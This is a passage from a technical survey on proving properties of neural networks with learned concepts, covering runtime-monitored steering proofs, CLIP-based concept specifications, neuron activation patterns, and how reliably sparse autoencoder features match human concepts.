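The first lemma covers every vector, including those that no image produces, so verification can easily fail on spurious counterexamples. For the second lemma, a verifier can compute a suitable S by propagating bounds from the pixels through the network, but Cheng and colleagues found that this does not help much. If every pixel may take any value in its range, verification always ends in counterexamples such as images without texture, which experts reject because no camera on a road would record them.

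They therefore replace S with a smaller region around the activations of the training images. In the simplest version, they record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. If a neuron's values on the training images run from −0.1 to 0.6, the verifier assumes that they always stay in that range. This region may leave out activations that real images produce, so the second lemma no longer applies as it stands. A monitor in the car therefore checks each new activation and raises a warning if it falls outside the region. The proof then covers only images for which the monitor raises no warning. Cheng and colleagues recommend such a monitor even without a proof, since an unusual value close to the output can be a sign of gaps in the training data or of conditions the system was not designed for.

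As with interval bounds, separate limits for each neuron were too loose in practice. Suppose two training images give the activations (3, 2) and (1, 0), and the output is forbidden whenever a₂ is larger than a₁. Both images are safe, but the smallest box around them also contains (1, 2), which is forbidden, so the proof fails. Cheng and colleagues sometimes also record the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the example, a₁ − a₂ is 1 for both images, so this constraint excludes (1, 2) and the proof succeeds. The monitor can check such differences with very little computation.

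Cheng and colleagues built regions of this kind from recordings of one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes, and used them to prove that the Audi network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, which is the more interesting property because the mistake is more plausible. They suspect that the network is at fault, but they do not report a real image on which it makes this mistake, so the region may also have been too loose.

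### What the miss probability guarantees

A classifier for road bends will sometimes be wrong, so Cheng and colleagues divide all inputs into four groups, according to whether the road bends right and whether the classifier detects a right bend. The proof covers every input with κ(h(x)) = 1, so the network can produce a forbidden output on a right bend only when the classifier misses the bend. Let γ be the probability that an input shows a right bend that the classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on every training image of a missed right bend.

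This number is easy to misread because γ is a share of all inputs, not of the right bends. If 5% of camera images show a right bend and the classifier misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof leaves out one right bend in five. If the classifier never detected a right bend, γ would be 5% and the guarantee would still be 95%. The proof would then be trivial, since no activation has κ(a) = 1, and the only remaining evidence would be the proviso, which amounts to an ordinary test on the training images. The share of right bends that the classifier misses is more informative, but estimating it requires labelled images that were not used to train the classifier. Cheng and colleagues give no estimate of γ for the Audi network.

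The monitor cannot detect these misses because it compares an activation with the recorded limits, and the activation for a right bend that the classifier overlooks may lie well inside them. The monitor can therefore check the proof's assumption about the region while the car is driving, but not its assumption about the concept.

For some concepts, no useful classifier existed. When Cheng and colleagues tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, the trained classifier did hardly better than chance. They explain that a network that reduces an image to a waypoint tends to discard whatever it does not need for the waypoint, so little else is left close to the output. If the output does not depend on vehicles in adjacent lanes, a rule about how to steer when one is present is probably false, and Cheng and colleagues expect that more data or a targeted search would turn up a counterexample. The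 failure also shows a trade-off in the method, because cutting the network closer to the output leaves the verifier with less to analyse but fewer concepts to use.

### Concepts from a second network

A property can still refer to a concept that the network has discarded if a separate network detects that concept. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) train a second network to recognise the concept from the pixels and use its output in properties such as "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must issue a command to slow down". They translate these properties into constraints for the verifier Marabou and test the approach on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

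This makes the concept independent of the network under test. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks for important concepts. However, the verifier has to analyse both networks from the input pixels onward, whereas Cheng and colleagues had to analyse only the last few layers of one. The proof still depends on the concept detector, since the property does not cover stop signs that the second network misses.

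In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) found a way to take concepts from a second network, CLIP, without having to verify it. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on captioned images to turn pictures and text into vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic", they average CLIP's vectors for many captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", so nobody has to label images for the concept.

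Their specification language, Con_spec, combines two kinds of statement with "and", "or" and "not". One is `predict(truck)`, which is true if the classifier's answer is "truck". The other, called a strength predicate, compares two concepts: `wheels > ears` is true if the image's vector is more similar to the direction for wheels than to the one for ears. A typical specification is

`predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears`

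If this holds, the network predicts "truck" only when it also represents wheels more strongly than ears, which Mangal and colleagues interpret as being right for the right reasons. Comparing concepts avoids having to choose a threshold for each one.

The network they verify is ResNet18, an image classifier with its own activation space. To carry CLIP's directions over, they fit an affine map that turns a ResNet18 activation a into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image:

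r(a) = Ta + v

The matrix T and the vector v minimise the average squared error over the training images. On test images the map reaches an R² of 0.786, which means that it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for two concepts, scaled to length one. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the strength predicate is

(r(a)·q₁) / ‖r(a)‖ > (r(a)·q₂) / ‖r(a)‖

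The length of r(a) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(q₁ − q₂)·(Ta + v) > 0

This is a linear inequality in a, so a strength predicate is a half-space, just like a linear probe. The boundary comes from captions for a strength predicate and from labelled images for a linear probe.

### Reducing the check to one layer

The head of this ResNet18 is its last layer, a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into scores for ten classes, and the layers below it form the encoder. Mangal and colleagues prove that a Con_spec specification holds for the whole network on a set B of images exactly when it holds for the head alone on h(B), the set of activations that the encoder produces from B. This is because both kinds of statement depend on the image only through its activation, and so do their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". The verifier can therefore leave out both the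 encoder and CLIP's image encoder.

To check a specification, the verifier looks for an activation that violates it. For `predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears`, it solves a linear program with 512 unknowns, the entries of a:

- maximise ε, subject to
- lᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every entry i,
- the score for "truck" is at least as high as each of the nine other scores,
- (q_ears − q_wheels)·(Ta + v) ≥ ε.

The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ describe the region. If no activation in the region allows a positive ε, the specification is proved there. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample and ε measures how badly it violates the specification. Each check took a few seconds at most. This is possible because the head is simple, but a head with non-linear layers would need a more powerful solver.

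Mangal and colleagues took their specifications from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 images in ten classes, in which people have marked 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. They call an attribute relevant to a class if it is marked in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks have 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 strength predicates for trucks, and 522 for all ten classes. Most of the truck predicates held at a high rate on test images of trucks, except those involving "text". For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only predicates that held on over 95% of the training images.

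### The results for trucks and cars

The theorem refers to h(B), the activations that images in B really produce, and nobody has an exact description of this set for all natural images of trucks. Mangal and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of box around known activations:

- A₁ is the smallest box around the activations of all images that the network classifies as trucks.
- A₂ uses only the images among these that really show trucks.
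- A₃ first sorts the images of a class into groups with similar neuron activity, using rules from a decision tree, and draws a separate box around each group. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The violations the solver found in A₁ and A₂ varied widely in size. Among the specifications for trucks, `rectangular > patterned` had the smallest violation, while `wheels > colored-eyes` had a large one. Every violation was smaller in A₂ than in A₁, but this is weaker evidence because A₂ is a smaller box inside A₁, so its maximum violation cannot exceed that of A₁.

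The A₃ boxes did better, with smaller violations overall. Different boxes satisfied different specifications, which Mangal and colleagues interpret as different ways of recognising a truck. Every specification held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these three contained only a single activation, with the lower bound equal to the upper bound in all 512 entries. For these boxes, the linear program only evaluates the condition at one point, so the proof establishes no more than a test on one image would.

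Mangal and colleagues verified CLIP itself, using a classifier made from captions. They checked boxes centred on the average activation of each class and found counterexamples in all cases. The violations grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the half-width of the box increased from a quarter of a standard deviation to two standard deviations. They conclude that properties hold only in small regions, and attribute many violations to noise in the region, meaning activations that correspond to no meaningful image.

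Like the box in the two-image example, these boxes contain combinations of values that probably no photograph produces, and the linear program can select one. Mangal and colleagues used plain boxes, without the limits on differences between neurons that Cheng and colleagues had found necessary. The violations therefore do not show that ResNet18 classifies trucks for the wrong reasons, and a tighter region might remove many of them.

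### Rules and patterns over neurons

Other researchers build predicates from individual neurons instead of directions. In feature-guided analysis, people mark a feature such as "pedestrian present" in a set of images, then fit a decision tree to find conditions on a few neurons that separate images with the feature from those without it. The method keeps only conditions that make no mistakes on the images used to build the tree. For example, a feature might be considered present if one neuron's activation is at most 0.68 and another's is at most 0.34. Such a condition defines a box, which a verifier can handle easily.

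Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on new networks in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* and compared their results with the original ones. Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule.

| Network's task | Average precision on test images | Average recall on test images |
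|---|---|---|
| Runway centre line (original study) | 77% | 62% |
| Objects in traffic (original study) | 74% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma types (replication) | 99.4% | 46% |

Some rules did much worse than the averages suggest. In the runway study, the rule for "no skid marks" was right about every training image it covered but correctly identified no test images. In the traffic study, the rule for "pedestrian present" had a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%. A safety proof that used this rule as its condition, as Cheng and colleagues used their classifier, would leave out about two thirds of the images with pedestrians. Even the very precise rules of the replication would leave out many, and misses matter more than false alarms when the concept is the condition of a property.

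The rules do not need a human concept. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that uses decision trees to find neuron conditions under which a network gives a particular answer, then calls the Marabou solver to prove the resulting rule. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the tool proved in 15 seconds that a rule for the digit 5 excludes all nine other answers. For a rule about the digit 2, it excluded six of the nine, and the solver timed out on the other three.

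These proofs hold only inside boxes drawn around the training images that satisfy the rule and around their activations. A new image can satisfy the rule and still lie outside the boxes. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, if necessary to a single image, where the proof is guaranteed to succeed. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP that predict when it classifies cars and trucks correctly. They tested these rules but did not prove them. On test images, the rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, and the rule for wrong answers had a precision of 36%.

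In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe a class by a neural activation pattern instead of a box. The pattern lists neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off. To find the pattern for the digit 1, they run the network on the training images of that digit. With δ = 0.99, a neuron goes on the "on" list if it is on for at least 99% of these images, and on the "off" list if it is on for at most 1%. A lower δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs satisfy the pattern and the proof becomes easier.

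For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network answers "1" for every possible input that follows the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of this digit, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. Robustness proofs around the training images cover none of the test images, because two people's handwriting differs by more than the permitted change. When δ = 1, the pattern covers 1,124 test images, but the proof fails. When δ = 0.90, it covers only 126.

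Geng and colleagues also proved for δ = 0.99 that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at once. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they took robustness problems known to have counterexamples and added a pattern as an extra condition. With δ = 0.90, they could then rule out one particular wrong answer for 3 of 7 images, even when they allowed changes ten times as large as in the original problem.

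A sequel, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for the smallest pattern that suffices for a proof, because a pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs. An exact search calls a verifier for every candidate, so it does not scale to large networks. For those networks, the paper estimates the pattern statistically, but verifying the estimates is still impractical.

These patterns are a baseline for interpretable features to beat. Running the network produces them with almost no extra computation, existing verifiers can use them, and they led to a proof over the whole input space without anyone knowing what the neurons represent.

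### What each proof takes for granted

A proof that involves a learned concept can depend on both the concept map (the classifier or direction that represents the concept) and the region the verifier searched.

| Proof | Depends on the concept map? | Depends on the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, second lemma | Yes, it must detect every right bend | No, S provably contains every activation |
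| Cheng and colleagues, Audi network | Yes | Yes, and a monitor checks it |
| Mangal and colleagues, ResNet18 | Yes, both the captions and the affine map | Yes, the activation must lie in the box |
| Gopinath and colleagues, digit 5 | No | Yes, the image and its activation must lie in the boxes |
| Geng and colleagues, digit 1 | No | No, the pattern is itself the condition |

The two proofs that need no concept map are about neurons and the network's answers, and anyone can check whether one applies to a new image by running the network. They do not establish that the answer is correct. For example, Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for the digit 1 but is labeled 7.

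The errors that matter in a concept map depend on whether the concept appears in the property's condition or its conclusion. Cheng and colleagues put it in the condition, "if the road bends right", so the proof does not cover bends that the classifier misses. Mangal and colleagues put it in the conclusion, "then wheels are stronger than ears", where the harmful error is a false positive, an image without wheels that still satisfies the comparison. A probe that is good enough for one kind of property may therefore be unsuitable for the other.

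Another weakness of reading concepts from the network's own activations is that if the encoder misrepresents an image, both the class and the concepts can be wrong. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that ResNet18 classifies as a ship. CLIP recognises the plane when it processes the picture itself, but also classifies it as a ship when given ResNet18's activation through the affine map. A specification that links ships to their typical attributes could therefore hold for this image despite the misclassification.

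A follow-up by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, measured how often errors arise in the encoder. On images that ResNet18 had got wrong, they compared CLIP's reading of the picture with its reading of the mapped activation. The encoder was responsible for about 90% of the errors on images that an attacker had altered and about 40% of ordinary errors. The concept detectors of Xie and colleagues work from the pixels and do not share the encoder, so they can in principle expose such errors.

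### From proofs to monitors and attacks

Much of the follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 uses concept predicates for purposes other than proofs. Hu and colleagues evaluate all pairs of the 18 attributes on each new image and compare the pattern of true and false values with the patterns typical of correct and incorrect answers. This detects both ordinary mistakes and attacks with about 80% accuracy. Mangal and colleagues had suggested such run-time checks as a way around the region problem. Each check applies only to the image the network has just received, so it needs no description of all possible images but gives no guarantee about later ones.

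A separate line of work uses rules that combine several concepts. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, added concept outputs to trained object detectors and watched for images that break logical rules between the concepts. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach linear probes to hidden layers, write rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and search for a small change to an image that makes the network break the rule. Fuzzy logic gives the whole rule a truth value between 0 and 1, which an ordinary gradient-based attack can lower step by step.

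The probes can be at different layers, which eases the conflict that Cheng and colleagues encountered. Dankworth and colleagues note that simple visual concepts such as a shape may be present mainly in early layers and fade later. They also criticise CLIP as a source of concepts because its text directions can be imprecise for similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon". However, probing an early layer gives the verifier more layers to analyse.

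Dankworth and colleagues prove that adding concepts to the condition of a rule can only reduce the set of outputs that count as violations. To violate "red and octagonal implies stop sign", an image must no longer be classified as a stop sign while both probes stay positive, whereas a standard attack only has to change the classification. A verifier would also have fewer violations to rule out. But an attack that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, and a successful attack does not show what went wrong. If the changed image is still classified as a stop sign but the "octagonal" probe is no longer positive, either the network has stopped relying on the shape or the attack has only made the probe inaccurate.

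## Does a feature match the human concept it is named after?

Calling a feature "pedestrian" implies that it turns on for exactly the inputs that show a pedestrian. This is wrong if any input is a miss, which shows a pedestrian but leaves the feature off, or a false positive, which turns the feature on but shows no pedestrian.

As with the classifier for road bends, false positives only make it harder to prove something about every pedestrian, but the proof does not cover pedestrians that the feature misses. The miss probability γ of Cheng and colleagues measures how often such misses occur.

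### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three increasingly strict kinds of match. Let X be the set of activations in the data, C the part of X that belongs to the concept, and M a non-empty set of features. As before, region(M) contains the activations at which every feature in M is on.

- The features detect the concept if region(M) contains C, apart from activations with probability zero.
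- They separate the concept if region(M) contains all of C and no other activation in X.
- They approximate the concept to within ε if region(M) and C disagree on a set of probability at most ε, where the probability distribution may cover the whole activation space and not just X.

Detection rules out misses, but a feature that is always on satisfies it for every concept. Separation also rules out false positives, though only among the activations in X. The region may still extend into parts of the space that contain no data, and a verifier may have to search those parts too. Approximation penalises this if the distribution gives those parts any weight.

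Verifying a statement of the form "whenever the concept is present" requires the feature to detect the concept on every permitted input that shows it. Detection on the data is only evidence of this. A small ε does not guarantee it either, because the remaining disagreement may consist of inputs where the concept is present but the feature misses it.

### What combinations of features can separate

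For ReLU features, the answer depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Let D be the activations in X that do not belong to the concept. Zhang and colleagues prove two conditions:

1. One feature can separate C from D exactly when the hull of C does not meet the hull of D or its boundary.
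2. Several features, all of which must be on, can separate C from D exactly when the hull of C contains no point of D and no point that D comes arbitrarily close to.

Five points in a plane illustrate both. One is at the centre, (0, 0), and the other four are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). If the concept is the centre alone, no single feature works, because the centre lies in the convex hull of the other four points. Two features are enough if one is on where x + y < 1 and the other is on where x + y > −1. Both are on at the centre, but only one is on at each outer point.

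Now let the concept be the four outer points, so the centre is the only point outside it. The score of a ReLU feature is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its score at the centre is the average of its scores at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A feature that is on at both of these points is also on at the centre. This holds for every feature in the combination, so adding more features cannot exclude the centre.

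The same reasoning shows that every combination that covers C also covers its hull, which proves half of the second condition. The other half holds because a flat boundary can separate any single point outside the hull from the hull. With finitely many data points, one feature for each point of D is always enough.

The limit applies only to combinations in which every feature must be on. The two features from the first case also solve the second, because the outer points are exactly those where at least one of the two is off. A verifier can represent this set if it records off-conditions and keeps several abstract states. A single TopK feature can sometimes represent it too, as in the earlier example, where the feature is on below −1 and above 1 but off in between.

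Similarly, ReLU features can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept is convex, except on a set of probability zero. For a smoothly rounded convex concept in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of m features by a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of features cuts this bound to a quarter in two dimensions, but in eleven dimensions, halving the bound takes 32 times as many features.

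### What trained dictionaries achieve

The theorems allow any choice of weights, so they show which features could exist but not which ones training finds. To study what training finds, Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic and real data. They measured how well features matched concepts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 1 only if there are no misses and no false positives.

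On synthetic data, the best single ReLU feature for a concept surrounded by others, like the centre of the five points, reached an F1 of 0.41, and a combination of seven reached 0.89. With TopK, one feature reached 0.44 and three reached 0.96. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

The gains on real data varied. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five ReLU features raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. Of 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with several features. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the ReLU and TopK architectures, 12 of the 15 concepts scored best with a single TopK feature, whose region already depends on competing features.

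The combination of features with the best F1 may not be the best for a safety condition. Requiring one more feature to be on can remove false positives, but it can never recover a miss and often adds new misses. An engineer who wants to cover every pedestrian may therefore prefer a single broad feature with a lower F1.

Zhang and colleagues tested features of the language model Gemma-2-2B against concepts with unambiguous definitions, such as "starts with b". They used about 169,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. For each letter in each of 36 dictionaries, they considered the features that were on for at least 70% of the letter's tokens and chose the one that was on for the fewest tokens overall. The chosen feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the chosen features were too broad. One chosen for b, for example, was also on for "getBean"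 and "listBox".

### Features that respond to several concepts

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to replace polysemantic neurons with features that each have one meaning, but their features can be polysemantic too. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training can get stuck at such a solution. Suppose that one concept always gives the activation (1, 0) and another, equally common, gives (0, 1). A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 has two features, enough to represent both concepts perfectly. If feature 1 has the higher score on both activations, it is on for both concepts, and its best reconstruction of each is their average, (0.5, 0.5). Feature 2 is never on, and a small change to its weights does not turn it on, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

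Such mergers are common when very few features can be active at once. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data with overlapping concepts and described each concept by the features that were active for all its training examples. When about two features were active at a time, 59% of the concepts with ReLU and 76% with TopK had the same description as another concept. With about 64 active, roughly three quarters of the concepts had a description that covered no other concept completely.

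Polysemanticity causes false positives. If a feature labelled "cat" also activates on cars, a verifier checking "whenever a cat is present, the network answers with an animal" will find a car as a counterexample, even if the network handles every cat correctly.

### Split and absorbed concepts

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split removes an ambiguity, but a concept can also split into parts that people would rather keep together. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had two features for tokens that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

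If either of these features is labeled "starts with L", it misses the tokens that belong to the other. Proving the property once for each feature fixes this by covering every token that activates at least one of them, as long as we have found all the features the concept is split across.

Absorption is harder to notice. In the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was on for most such tokens but off for "short", where a feature for that word was on instead. The direction of the "short" feature had a component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature normally would. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, the "short" feature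 no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary S-word has the activation u, and "short" has u + v. There are two ways to reconstruct both exactly:

| | Features on for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
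|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | u with coefficient 1, and v with coefficient 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | (u + v)/√2 with coefficient √2 | √2λ ≈ 1.41λ |

In the second row, the S feature has to be off for "short". The encoder can do this by using the score (u − v)·a, which is 1 for an ordinary S-word and 0 for "short". The condition is still a half-space, but it excludes "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small experiment with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

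Absorption makes a feature miss cases of its concept, so it directly weakens a statement that begins "whenever the concept is present". A proof about the S feature would not cover "short", and examples on which the feature is on cannot reveal the omission. Chanin and colleagues find such cases by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept. None of the features they tested matched the probe's F1, and anyone who has a good probe could use it as the predicate instead.

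Adding the absorbing features fixes absorption less completely than adding the split features fixes splitting. In one TopK dictionary, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for s missed 682 tokens that start with s. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was on instead. Adding that feature would recover those tokens but would also wrongly include "estanding". About half of the tokens covered by absorbing features did not start with the right letter. In other cases, the misses were spread across many features, each responsible for about 1%.

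Allowing more features to be on at once reduces absorption but produces other errors. Chanin and colleagues found that the sparsest dictionaries tended to have first-letter features with few false positives and many misses, while dense dictionaries had the reverse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the chance that a general feature was on when a more specific one was on rose from 41% to 91% and then 99% as the dictionaries became denser, but by then the features had become polysemantic. For a safety condition, where misses matter most, a denser dictionary than interpretability researchers usually prefer might be better.

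### Labels based on the strongest examples

A feature's name usually comes from the inputs with the largest coefficients. But the on-condition also includes inputs whose coefficient is barely positive, and these may have little in common with the strongest examples, in which case the label has false positives. Raising the threshold removes some of them but can add misses.

Researchers often check labels with an automated test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model writes a description of the feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second copy of the model then reads 100 other texts, half of which turn the feature on, and uses the description to predict which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions.

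A feature can score high on such a balanced test and still be off for most of the texts that fit its label. Suppose a feature is on for 1% of all texts, and the description fits 90% of the texts that turn it on and 10% of those that don't. The score is then 90%. Among 10,000 ordinary texts, the description fits 90 of the 100 that turn the feature on and 990 of the other 9,900. The feature is therefore on for only 90 of the 1,080 texts that fit its label, or about 8%. A proof about the feature would leave out more than nine tenths of the cases a reader would expect from the label.

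Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the feature for b. A written rule for when this feature is on scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. They describe the feature as closer to "the letter near the start" than to "starts with b".

Small changes to an input, such as the paraphrases that Huang and colleagues used, can also change which features are active, so a label can fit one input but not a close variant of it.

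### Different dictionaries from different runs

Because training starts from random weights, two runs on the same data can produce different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur across runs. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

The share of features that recur across training runs depends on how researchers measure it and how they train the autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) notes that earlier work had found an overlap of more than 90% for GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. In its own experiments, the overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions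 exceeds 0.9. After about 200 million training activations, 20% of the features in dictionaries of 16,384 had a match in another run. For dictionaries of 2,048, the figure was 31% after about half as much training.

According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they span similar low-dimensional subspaces in every run. Such a subspace narrows the search for a predicate but does not determine where the predicate's boundary should be. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether 640 features from vision models carried over to four other runs. Depending on the setting, 50, 211 or 368 of them carried over to all four. On most of the autoencoders, these features accounted for more of the variation in the activations than random sets of the same size did.

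Instability casts doubt on a feature's label, but it does not invalidate a proof, because the proof is about one particular half-space. Suppose two runs each produce a feature labelled "pedestrian", and the two features disagree on 10% of inputs. At least one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so their average error rate is at least 5%. The disagreement can be measured without labelled data, but it does not show whether the errors are misses or false positives.

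One response is to design autoencoders that give the same result every time. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data lead to nearly the same directions and coefficients, apart from the order and signs of the features. The paper proves that stable directions alone do not make an autoencoder identifiable. For example, in the toy dictionary from the background section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) equals the third direction alone, but also 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the activation perfectly, yet turn on entirely different features.

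To address this, Nelson and colleagues allow negative coefficients, so that a concept and its opposite can share one direction. They also add a training term that keeps directions that are active together close to perpendicular. In one version, the encoder calculates the coefficients in several steps instead of one. They prove that two training runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, the directions are distinct enough and the data contain varied enough combinations of features.

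To test this, they matched the features of two runs and divided the number active in both runs by the number active in either. They trained on synthetic data and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| TopK with negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
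| Plus near-perpendicular directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Plus multi-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method is almost perfectly stable on the simpler of two synthetic datasets, but less stable than standard TopK on both real models. Each input has 40 active features on the real models, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard TopK runs agree on about 23 of them, and an overlap of 0.63 means they agree on about 31.

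If coefficients can be negative, a nonzero coefficient can mean either the concept or its opposite, so the predicate must specify the sign. Even a feature that is identical in every run may not match its label, because every run could produce the same wrong boundary.

### Comparison with random features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on synthetic activations built from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as researchers have found in real networks. Each autoencoder had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

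All four architectures explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. They found almost exclusively the most frequent directions. This suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to have no feature of their own, which matters for verification because safety requirements often concern rare situations. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, so the result depends strongly on the architecture and the data.

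The synthetic test left out correlations between features, which real networks have, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only slightly from its random start. A third fixed the encoder rows, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

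Korznikov and colleagues compared random baselines with fully trained autoencoders on three common tests. On the automated label test, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. On probing, where a classifier has to recognise a concept from one feature, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On editing, where researchers change a model's answer about one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. The researchers conclude that high scores on these tests do not establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

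The headline numbers come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B are less even:

| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For predicates, the last row is the most relevant, because the encoder determines when a feature is on. The first two baselines have random or nearly random decoder directions, but their encoders are trained, so the conditions that turn a feature on are learned. Only the frozen encoder gives half-spaces in random directions, and it does clearly worse than full training. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the label test, while trained features averaged 0.90. Across all models and baselines in the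 study, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

Learned on-conditions match human concepts better than random ones, but by less than the fluent labels suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Any proposal to use features as predicates should include the same comparison between learned and random on-conditions.

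### Training with named concepts

Another response is to specify the concepts in advance. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides an autoencoder for vision models into two parts. The first has one unit for each chosen concept, which learns from labelled images to detect whether the concept is present and where. The second learns whatever else is needed to reconstruct the activation.

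In a test on photographs of faces, the concept units' reconstruction error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large on the background as on the face, while an earlier method showed almost no difference. This is evidence that the units contain mainly information about the face, but the test does not measure how often they miss a concept. The labels come from other AI models, so any systematic mistakes in those models become part of the concept.

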